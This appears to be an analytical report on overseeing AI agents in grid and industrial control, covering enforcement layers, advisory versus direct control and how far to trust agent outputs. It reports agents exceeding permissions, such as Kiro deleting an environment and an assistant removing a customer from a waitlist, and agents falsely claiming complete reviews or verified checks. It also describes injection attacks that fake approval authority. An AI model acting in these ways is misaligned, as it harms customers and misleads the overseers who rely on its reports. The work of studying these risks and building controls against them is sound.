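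The nearest case is an interruption at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, in December 2025. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from Amazon employees. They said engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment, which caused a 13-hour disruption. They also said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that no second person had to approve the changes.

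Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. But an agent that uses an engineer's role is exposed to any errors in how that role was set up, which is a good reason to give the agent its own, narrower role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

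A smaller incident shows what can happen when a service doesn't properly enforce a rule. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. The notice lists poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such behaviour more likely.

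### The Greek transmission study

Mylonas and colleagues report the most detailed test of an enforcement layer for a grid agent. Their network twin represents the Greek transmission system with 35 buses and 46 lines, using historical measurements. The agent had nine tools, none of which could operate equipment. Three required approval: one that simulates losing a power line and two that start new forecasts.

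The layer enforced four rules on every run:

- Only tools on the whitelist execute.
- No run exceeds its step budget.
- No tool with side effects executes without an operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer comes from the backend (the solvers and databases behind the tools), not from the model.

To enforce the last rule, the layer gives the model a list of labelled results and requires it to cite numbers by label. On the feeder, the agent would write that the highest voltage is F1, and the layer would replace F1 with 1.042 per unit and the time of the estimate. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results.

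The researchers wrote 118 tasks. Most were either routine work, such as retrieving a day's load or simulating the network at a given hour, or actions that needed approval. Others involved malformed requests, missing data or failed services, and 14 were attacks. In one attack, someone had hidden instructions in the descriptions of network components. In others, the user claimed authority to skip approval or tried to reuse an old approval token.

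In the main test, Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small model, did every task five times, for 590 runs. It chose the right tool with the right arguments in 96.5% of the runs scored for this, and completed 93.7% of all tasks. The researchers then ran the full set three times on each of four models, for 1,416 runs.

| Model | Tool selection | Task success | Runs in which all four rules held |
|---|---|---|---|
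| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 96.8% | 94.1% | 354 of 354 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 93.5% | 89.8% | 354 of 354 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.7% | 92.4% | 354 of 354 |
| Command-R 35B | 94.6% | 91.0% | 354 of 354 |

The models differed in how well they did the work, but not in whether they stayed within the rules. The layer had to enforce those rules in the main test, where it blocked all 15 of the model's proposals to use a tool outside the whitelist.

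Enforcement added 12 milliseconds to a request with one user and 16 with eight simultaneous users. The model took almost two seconds, so the delay hardly matters for supervisory work. These timings come from requests that only read data, and they don't include the time a person would need to consider an approval. In the approval tasks, the test program approved the proposals in place of an operator.

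The researchers also removed the layer and ran the 118 tasks three times with Mistral-Nemo. In all 45 runs that required approval, the agent executed the action without it, and only 39.2% of answers (107 of 273) contained numbers that the backend supported. With the layer in place, the agent never executed an action without the required approval, and 100% of answers contained supported numbers.

The first result is less dramatic than it sounds. Without a gate, requesting a tool is the same as running it, so the model didn't have to evade anything. The 45 runs (15 tasks, three times each) show that nothing else in the system would have stopped the action.

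The 39.2% figure also reflects several changes at once. Removing the layer took away the labelled results, the summaries and the execution controls, and the researchers changed the prompt to match. When they switched off only the summaries and the final check on answers, 93.2% of answers to numerical tasks still had supported numbers. Most of the drop therefore comes from the combined changes, and the study doesn't show how much each one contributed.

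Tests that disabled one control at a time are easier to interpret. Without the argument check, 18 of 36 malformed requests executed. Without the approval gate, all 45 gated actions went ahead. Without the step budget, one run made 14 tool calls. In each case, the controls that didn't depend on the missing one kept working. The researchers also replaced the language model with a fixed program that picked tools by simple rules. All four safety rules still held, but correct tool selection fell to 77.4%. This supports their claim that the control layer enforces the rules, while the model interprets varied requests.

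Enforcement may also make an agent more useful. Without the enforcement layer, Mistral-Nemo's success on ordinary tasks fell from 92.5% to 47.3%, though it chose the right tool almost as often as before. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted answers with unsupported numbers as failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) makes a similar case for much simpler checks, in which a few lines of code inspect a tool's arguments and the current data. These checks can raise task success by blocking an early error that would silently corrupt the data and make the rest of the task impossible.

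The researchers assumed that attackers could influence the operator's requests, the measurement data and the availability of services, but not the layer itself. The tests therefore don't cover an attacker who breaks into the layer or finds another route to the tools. The 118 tasks were also fairly repetitive, with 87 distinct request texts, which limits what can be concluded about live operation even from 1,416 clean runs.

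### Compliance is not physical safety

An agent can follow all four rules and still do the wrong thing. In three of the main runs, the operator's request named two power lines, but the agent proposed to simulate the loss of only one. The layer correctly held the proposal for approval, and the run counted as compliant. The monitor in *Agenra* has the same limitation. It checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but it can't check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

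The rule about numbers has a similar gap. In 11 of the main runs, the agent reported genuine backend results that didn't answer the question, because it had chosen the wrong tool or arguments. For example, it used a generation forecast to answer a question about load, or simulated a neighbouring hour. The layer printed the source and time beside each number, so an attentive operator could have noticed the error.

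The more serious failure on the feeder begins when a faulty sensor reads the voltage too low, as in the earlier example. The agent requests six releases of 200 kW each, spaced two minutes apart. The tool is on the whitelist, the sites and limits are valid, the total fits the calculated headroom of 1.2 MW, and the operator approves each release. The layer records all six actions as compliant, but the feeder's voltage is now over the limit.

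## Advice or direct control

An operator approved all six releases in that example, and the feeder still went over its limit. This raises the questions of what such approvals achieve and whether an AI system should ever change equipment settings without one. An advisory system recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. Under direct control, the system's output changes the settings without a person approving each change.

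### The case for advice

The main official statement of this case is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published in December 2025. It is voluntary and covers narrow learned models as well as language models.

The agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in an industrial setting. A language model can invent a plausible reading, and CISA and ASD's ACSC write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Any learned model can also drift, losing accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. A model fitted to the feeder before the factory opened, for instance, could misjudge how much solar power the feeder can take now. Rare, dangerous conditions are hard to capture in training data, so a model may be least reliable when an error would do the most harm.

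Advice from an unreliable agent is safer than direct control only if the operator has the time and the means to notice its errors. Otherwise, the operator may follow a wrong recommendation.

The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An agent that may release one site every two minutes could raise six sites in ten minutes while the operator deals with something else. The agencies add that tighter coupling between automated actions makes cascading failures more likely. The risk depends on how fast the process moves and how large each step is. Limiting the rate or size of changes also gives operators more time to respond, without requiring anyone to approve each change.

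The remaining argument is that there is no accepted way to certify these systems. The agencies say that AI may not meet critical infrastructure's safety standards, and that international AI standards mostly address office IT. Auditors may be unable to trace why a model made a decision. Researchers are developing tools to explain models' decisions, but the agencies say it is unclear whether these would be adequate for OT.

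Utilities seem to have trouble with much simpler records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is one person's estimate, but regulators also lack information. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. Since the commission is still collecting that list, it is probably some way from certifying any of the uses.

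Knuckey, in an opinion column for the trade publication RTO Insider, worries about bringing random behaviour into systems that engineers designed to be deterministic. Randomness makes certification harder, because testing one answer gives engineers less evidence about the next. The problem applies mainly to language models, since engineers can make a narrow controller return the same output whenever it receives the same measurements.

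The certification argument could hold even for a controller that works well, because an operator would still have no agreed way to show a regulator that it does.

Despite these arguments, the agencies don't rule out active control by AI without a human in the loop. They tell operators to "limit" it, for reasons of safety and delay. Their list of uses includes small models in local controllers that help keep equipment in a known safe state. Where AI updates control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, points at which a person can step in, and a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. In its announcement of the guidance, NSA (2025) reserves the human in the loop for "critical decisions".

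The agencies also describe risks that remain when AI only advises operators. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. False alarms distract them, and a constant stream of recommendations could make the distraction worse.

### The case for direct control

Supporters of direct control argue that some decisions are too fast or too numerous for people. E&E News reported that researchers at RTE (France's grid operator), EPRI (a US electricity research institute) and other partners expect renewables, car chargers and customer-owned generation to make grids too complex and fast-moving for human operators to manage without AI. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* quotes Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who says that a grid can have billions of plausible future scenarios, while operators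 analyse only a few.

Both statements support using AI, but neither is an argument for giving it direct control. An advisory system could screen a billion scenarios overnight and give the operator one recommendation. Direct control would be justified only if there were too many *actions* for operators to handle, or if the actions couldn't wait for them.

Protective relays and other conventional devices already handle most actions that can't wait, and language-model agents are too slow to replace them. The argument for giving agents direct control is much stronger for adjustments needed every few minutes, day and night. A person could make any one of these adjustments, but making all of them is tedious, and people doing tedious work get tired and skip things.

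Operators also make mistakes, so it is unfair to compare an AI system with a perfect operator. However, there is little evidence that AI control reduces human error. Yokogawa (2023), the Japanese automation company, says its learned controller helped to prevent human error by ending manual inputs at a chemical plant, but it gives no error counts from before or after.

Supporters can also point to systems that have run real equipment within fixed bounds. Google and Yokogawa have published the best-known examples.

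### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. This arrangement cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

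The operators prompted the move to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said they had learned some better practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

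Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the one that should use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. The people on shift could make any one of these decisions in time, but making all 288 each day would be a lot of work.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including these. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checks it again against a separate set of constraints. If the AI still breaks a constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules. The second check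 is the most relevant to a grid because it runs on site, so a fault in the cloud-based model doesn't disable it, though it still relies on correct sensor readings.

Direct control improved the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, compared with the historical baseline. The 40% figure from the advisory stage may use a different baseline, so the two results don't show that people did better. But Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system in a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

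This account comes from the developers, covers less than a year, and leaves out how often the safeguards activated. The system could have saved 30% whether it fell back to its ordinary rules every week or never did. The account also dates from 2018, so it doesn't show whether Google still runs the system.

Later trials tested the approach outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) describes live experiments run with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, at two sites. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes. The researchers trained theirs on existing data, since letting it experiment on a live building would have been expensive and unsafe. The controller cut energy use by about 9% at a university's chiller plant and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

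In both buildings, the AI chose setpoints and the existing controllers tracked them. When the AI found no safe action, it handed control back to the building's usual rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad or lasting rollout.

### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa's case is better documented and has lasted longer. It concerns a column in Yokkaichi that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, which used to belong to JSR Corporation.

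Most of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand. They had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. Conventional controllers had failed at this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, which comes to roughly 3,400 rounds of adjustment in 35 days.

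The two companies introduced the controller gradually:

1. They built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it with reinforcement learning.
2. They checked its decisions against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and then against live data. Veteran operators judged its instructions. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain, the team went back to training.
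3. For six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set the two valves itself.

Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran for 840 hours and that the products met the plant's standards. People monitored it and essentially didn't need to intervene. A manager at ENEOS Materials told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrained its outputs, and the plant's alarms, interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown stayed in place. Operators could switch the controller off and return to normal control.

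The switch-off option was awkward to use. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that hadn't occurred to them. Nothing was wrong, but an operator can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar move is clever or mistaken. The six months of advice presumably helped, but the operators still weren't sure.

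ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after running it for about another year. Over that year, outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the plant used 40% less steam for this task than under manual control. According to Control Global, by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

The 2022 test was too short to distinguish a very reliable controller from a fairly ordinary one. Even if an operator had to take over once every 12 days on average, at random, a 35-day run without a takeover would happen about one time in twenty. By the same arithmetic, four years without a problem suggests that problems come less than once every 16 months or so. That is good for a controller whose mistakes other equipment can catch, but poor for a device that is supposed to prevent an explosion.

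Yokogawa's accounts also differ slightly on a point relevant to drift. In 2023, the company said that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new, more stable version started up after the scheduled shutdown in spring 2022. If both accounts describe the same shutdown, the controller's tolerance of changes to the plant is less certain than the first account implies.

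All of this information comes from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The controller's long routine use is still meaningful evidence, since a manufacturer has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product.

### Other plants, and the grid

Yokogawa has since taken the same method to the energy industry. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated controllers that directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less electricity, though the companies were still evaluating the system. The companies call these narrow learned controllers "agents", but they are not language models that choose tools. In Japan, an AI system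 has also run a butadiene unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023).

Power grids have no equally well-documented case of direct control. The recent projects that grid organisations describe are mostly advisory. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot at California's grid operator in which a language model helps staff process requests for planned maintenance. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools that would help operators respond to storms and attacks, and AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the lab hopes to reduce hallucination, among other problems. Wilden lists forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first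 among utilities' current uses of AI. The evidence for direct control therefore comes from cooling systems and chemical processes, and a grid operator has to judge how much of it applies to a feeder.

### RAND's simulated grid

A simulation from RAND, a US research organisation, seems to support keeping AI in an advisory role. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), grid performance fell as more operators used AI, though the cause was more specific than AI use in general.

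The simulation is a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for consumers. At each step, the program picks one company at random, and that company chooses how much to generate or consume. Its payoff depends on its own costs or benefits, with a heavy penalty if total supply and demand don't match. The researchers track a single measure of the whole system's performance.

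Companies usually choose good actions, but not always. The probability that a company picks action a is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff from that action, T sets how strongly the company favours the best option, and the sum runs over every action a′ on its menu. Poor actions have a low probability that never quite reaches zero.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI as four advantages and tested them one at a time. A company with AI could either choose from every possible action instead of only those close to its current one, act more often, lose its communications less often, or pick the best action more reliably. They gave each advantage to between one and about a dozen companies of each type, and ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

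Only the wider menu of options caused the fall. With three AI users of each type, the system reached its best state quickly and mostly stayed there, but with six or more, a growing number of runs dropped into a much worse state. This happened because a company with a full menu occasionally makes a huge mistake, and the next company may be unable to compensate or may make a mistake of its own. A short menu allows only small mistakes, which the next company can usually correct.

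When the researchers restricted the AI users to actions near their current ones, the collapses stopped, but peak performance was lower. The measure settled at around −970,000, compared with about −15,000 in the runs with few AI users and −4.5 million in the bad state in the basic version of the game.

RAND's popular account gives a different explanation, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. This doesn't happen in the simulation, because its companies don't try to interpret each other. RAND also concludes that AI on the grid needs active human oversight. That may well be right, but the simulation doesn't test it, because all the companies act directly, with or without AI, and nobody reviews their actions.

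The study has other limits, most of which Tapia and colleagues state. It is a working paper without formal peer review, and they couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. The game has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and it represents AI as a longer menu of options in a formula, not as a trained model. The study modestly supports limiting the size of each action, as the 200 kW cap does on the feeder, but provides very little evidence on whether a person should approve each action.

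### How much of the dispute remains

The agencies warn most firmly against letting language models make safety decisions. Google and Yokogawa used narrow controllers to find the cheapest setting within limits that other equipment enforced. An operator could therefore accept the warning and still install Yokogawa's controller.

Neither company relied on its AI system to decide when conditions had become dangerous, so their results are not evidence that a narrow controller could replace an interlock or a protective relay. The lack of accepted certification is a strong reason not to try. It matters less for optimisation, because the certified protective equipment remains in place.

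It is harder to decide whether a language-model agent may optimise under direct control, as the solar agent would. Much of the benefit is the same, since someone would otherwise have to adjust ten export limits throughout the day. Yokogawa's controller always sets the same two valves, so engineers could replay past data and see what it would have done. An agent is harder to test because it may choose a different site, order or tool each time. If its only write tool changes one export limit by at most 200 kW, its possible effects on the equipment become much more like those of a narrow controller, however varied its reasoning.

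Mistakes are also riskier on the feeder than on the column. Yokogawa's controller kept the liquid within 5% of its target level, whereas the feeder's operator has only an estimate of the highest voltage. Voltage changes as soon as the inverters respond, so there is little time to notice a mistake. A bad release also affects every customer on the line, while a bad cooling decision mostly hurts the company that made it.

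Optimisation and safety are easy to confuse here. Raising an export limit to recover wasted solar power is optimisation. But if the agent's own output is the only evidence that the voltage will stay below 1.05, the agent is also making the safety decision. The agencies' warning then applies in full, even though the tool is narrow and the permission is valid. To keep the safety decision away from the agent, something else has to calculate the voltage and be able to refuse the release.

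It makes sense to give the agent less freedom where a mistake could do more harm. The operator could follow the Yokkaichi plant's example and run the agent as an adviser for at least six months, including a summer, recording each recommendation and the voltage that followed. After that, it could let the agent control releases directly when they leave a wide margin, for example when the predicted highest voltage is below 1.03. This afternoon's request, which starts from 1.042, would still go to a person. The operator would still be relying on a predicted voltage, so it would need a way to tell when a prediction is good enough to act on.

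## When to rely on an agent's output

Whether a predicted voltage of 1.048 is accurate enough depends on what the operator will do with it. On a planning chart, an error of 0.004 hardly matters. If the scheduling program has just raised six export limits because of that number, the same error puts the feeder over 1.05. Each decision to trust an output therefore covers one output, one use and the consequences of an error in that use. An operator who relies on an agent's forecasts to plan maintenance still has to decide whether to use them to release solar power.

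A good accuracy record helps, but a low average error can hide larger errors in the cases that matter. A voltage model might be off by only 0.001 on average over a year, largely because the solar panels produce nothing at night, but by 0.005 on sunny afternoons, when the agent asks for releases.

An agent's stated confidence is also an output of its model. If the agent writes that it is 99% sure, the receiving system needs a record of how often the agent has been right when it wrote that. A plausible explanation isn't enough either, because the agent could correctly explain that a factory's demand pulls the voltage down and still have started from a faulty reading.

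Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (Gangwar, Bains and Brahma, 2026) combines seven models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. When the models nearly agreed, in stable conditions early and late in the day, the error ranges could miss the true value too often. The researchers had to set a minimum value for the disagreement measure to prevent this. Models can also agree because they all use data from the same faulty sensor.

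### What to verify in each kind of output

The table lists six kinds of output that the solar agent might produce, with the checks a receiving system should make before using them.

| Output | Example | What to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed measurement | "The highest voltage is 1.042" | Which meter it came from, when the meter took the reading, volts or per unit, whether the value is physically possible, the meter's current scaling settings |
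| Calculated number | "Six releases will raise it to 1.048" | Which solver run produced it, the age of the state estimate, the units and base, whether the solver reached a solution in a plausible range, the version of the network twin |
| Forecast | "Site 4 will reach 80% of its rating at 14:00" | The model and its weather source, when it was issued and for what time, kW or percent, whether it exceeds the clear-sky maximum, the accuracy record of this model version |
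| Diagnosis | "The sensor at site 4 has failed" | The readings behind it and their dates, units and normal range, another sensor, the detector's version and how often its alarms are right |
| Proposed action | "Raise site 4 to 80%" | Who is asking, when the request expires, percent or kW, the permitted range, the state estimate and network version behind it |
| Claim to have checked | "I have verified the voltage" | The tool's own record, whether the check came after the last change, the units, values and sites it covered, the version of the tool and network twin |

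Range checks catch crude errors in relayed measurements. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (Golkar, de Oliveira and Alipour, 2026) uses a national US record of power outages. In that record, the number of customers without power exceeded the total number of customers at least once in 79 counties, by up to a factor of 12.5.

Missing readings are harder to handle. The outage record had no data for 46.3% of the county time slots in the study. The researchers left those slots blank, because filling them with zeros or the last known value would have recorded outages, or periods without outages, that nobody had observed. On the feeder, a meter might stop reporting after a reading of 1.042 while an agent keeps passing on that value with a new timestamp. The voltage would look steady even if it rose, so the receiving system needs the time of the reading as well as the time of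 the message.

Units and versions cause many of the errors in calculated numbers. On a 1 MW site, an export limit of "80" means 800 kW if the unit is percent, but 80 kW if it is kilowatts. The Greek rule that every number must come from backend results establishes where a number came from, but it doesn't help if the solver used last month's network twin, in which the factory's switch is open.

A forecasting model can look much better than it is when it is tested with data from after the forecast was issued. Golkar and colleagues demonstrated this with data on soil, snow and recent rainfall. When they matched these data to the time of the predicted outage, the "recent" rain included rain from the storm itself. When they used only data from before the forecast was issued, the skill score of these predictors fell by 42% to 53%. The receiving system should therefore request an accuracy record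 for forecasts made as far ahead as the one it receives, using only information available when each was issued.

How far to trust a diagnosis depends on the fault's base rate, meaning how common the fault is. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose one sensor in 1,000 is faulty and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. The operator will see about ten false alarms for each real fault, so an alarm is a poor reason to discard a sensor without checking a second one.

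A receiver who acts on an agent's proposal relies on the claim behind it, for example that the voltage will stay within its limit, because the proposed action itself is neither true nor false. Relying on that claim requires a physical prediction from outside the agent.

### Claims to have checked something

A claim to have checked something is probably the most tempting output to accept, because accepting it saves the receiver the work of checking.

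*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of these runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. When the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% in runs where it covered every file. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about gaps. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and refined them mainly against Claude Opus, so the rates may be lower for a task as short as a voltage check.

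Agents also falsely claim success in physical tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to make a robot handle objects, with 75 attempts per agent setup. The counts for three setups imply that 5% to 27% of their claims of success were false.

Sometimes an agent does run a test but claims more than the test supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a mock client and then reported that it should start normally with the real services. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, some agents vouched for code whose final version had never run. The solar agent could make either mistake, by simulating one release and reporting on six, or by changing its plan after the simulation.

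A false claim can also become a record that looks reliable to later readers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that added both flights in a booking to a calendar as confirmed without ever verifying the booking. The paper recommends judging a run by the state the tools observed and what the run produced, not by the agent's account alone. On the feeder, the receiver should look up the solver's log entry and compare its sites, values and time with the request. If no entry matches, the receiver should treat the voltage as unchecked.

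### The acceptance rule

Suppose that relying on an output brings a benefit B if the output is right and a loss L if it is wrong, while refusing it leaves things as they were. If p is the probability of error, accepting is worth on average

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when B is greater than p × (B + L), so the receiver should accept only if

p < B / (B + L)

In an invented example, a good release yields $200 in extra solar power and a bad one costs $1,000,000 in damage and disruption. The threshold is then 200 / 1,000,200, which is about 0.0002, or one error in 5,000.

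The threshold depends heavily on the loss. Letting a feeder briefly reach 1.051 would probably cost far less than $1,000,000. If the loss were $10,000, the threshold would be about 0.02, and the receiver could tolerate a hundred times as many errors.

Weather forecasters use a similar rule, based on the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss the event would cause. Golkar and colleagues calculated that their outage forecasts were most valuable to a utility with a ratio of 0.022. A utility with a different ratio would gain less from the same forecasts.

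The receiver rarely knows p directly. It can estimate p from the share of the agent's proposals that are unsafe, q, and the performance of a separate check. Suppose the check catches 95% of unsafe proposals and mistakenly rejects 2% of safe ones. The share of *approved* proposals that are unsafe is

0.05 × q / (0.05 × q + 0.98 × (1 − q))

The table works this out for a million proposals at two different base rates.

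| | 1 in 1,000 unsafe | 1 in 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe proposals approved | 50 | 500 |
| Safe proposals approved | 979,020 | 970,200 |
| Share of approvals that are unsafe | about 0.00005 | about 0.0005 |
| Average result per proposal | gain of $146 | loss of $306 |

Approval by the check is enough at the lower base rate, because 0.00005 is well below the threshold of 0.0002, but not at the higher one. Approval stops being enough when about 1 proposal in 250 is unsafe. For approval to be enough at 1 in 100, the check would have to catch about 98% of unsafe proposals.

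The base rate could easily rise tenfold on a real feeder, for example if an update changes how the agent picks sites or a sensor starts to read low. It also depends on the time of day, since a release that starts from 1.02 is much less likely to be unsafe than one that starts from 1.042. The check may also catch fewer than 95% of unsafe proposals when most of them exceed the limit only slightly. An operator should measure both rates separately for afternoons when the voltage is close to the limit, and measure them again after every update.

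### Calibration and conformal prediction

The acceptance rule works only if the probabilities match what happens. A calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. For numbers, forecasters usually state an interval, and the interval's coverage is the share of true values that fall inside it. A calibrated interval can still be too wide to help anyone plan. For example, a solar site always produces between 0% and 100% of its capacity, so a forecast of that range adds no information.

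*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) examines day-ahead solar forecasts that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory produced for 1,149 sites. At the Texas sites, the stated 90% intervals were far too narrow and contained the actual output only 47.9% of the time. For Texas as a whole, where local errors partly cancel, the figure was 77.5%. A simple correction based on past errors raised coverage at the sites to 90.1%, but it widened the average interval from 21% to 48% of a site's capacity.

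That correction was a form of conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how wide its intervals should be. The basic version takes four steps:

1. Set aside n past cases that the model did not learn from.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate.
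4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction.

With 99 past voltage predictions and a miss rate of 10%, the operator takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.003, a prediction of 1.048 becomes an interval from 1.045 to 1.051. The top of that interval exceeds the limit, so the receiver shouldn't accept the prediction as evidence that the release is safe.

The method comes with a guarantee, which *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) gives as

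Pr(y is inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the true value. This holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model simply gets wide intervals. It requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hold overall even if the intervals miss much more often on sunny afternoons. A 90% interval may miss one voltage in ten. Some of those misses are harmless because the voltage is lower than predicted, but this is still far from one error in 5,000. For a miss rate that low, the formula requires at least 4,999 past cases, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them. Collecting the cases at six releases a day would take more than two years, and the feeder would probably change in that time.

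### When conditions change

The outage study by Golkar and colleagues shows the effect such a change can have. They used forecasts from two AI weather models to predict outages in 2,491 US counties, setting the conformal intervals with 2023 data and testing them on 2024 data. The 90% intervals for outage severity covered 86.1% of cases overall, but coverage varied widely with the type of weather. It was above 83% for winter storms and wind but only 58.4% for floods and 47.6% for tropical cyclones.

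The calibration year had no major hurricane landfall on the US mainland, but the test year had three, so the two years were not exchangeable. An operator who trusted the overall figure would have been overconfident during the storms that caused the largest outages.

The researchers then calibrated the intervals separately for each type of weather, which raised coverage for tropical cyclones to 79.2% and made the intervals 11% wider on average. A utility couldn't have used this fix at the time, because the researchers took the weather type from reports written after each storm. Adding the model's training data to the calibration set reduced overall coverage to 79.1%, because a model makes smaller errors on data it has already seen.

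The feeder's operator has an advantage here because they know the hour and the demand before deciding. Gangwar and colleagues calibrated their solar forecasts separately for each hour of the day, and coverage stayed close to the target at four sites in different climates. But an operator can't calibrate for a group with no past cases, such as afternoons when a newly opened factory is running.

Continually updating the intervals with recent errors helps. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) reports that updating raised coverage for the worst-predicted series in an electricity dataset from around 40% to 85%, though it occasionally made results worse on a solar dataset. Updating can only respond to errors that have already happened, so it comes too late to prevent the first bad release.

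An alarm that detects changed conditions isn't enough either. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a change in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the tests gave almost no indication of which tasks would fail. An operator who gets this alarm should stop relying on the old intervals until new measurements show their current coverage.

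### Refusing an output

An agent can also abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks the information. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, treats this as the ideal behaviour, whether the agent says it is uncertain, defers to someone else or asks for clarification. Some agents in the test made up an answer, and others just waited. A receiving system should therefore treat silence as a missing answer and not assume that all is well.

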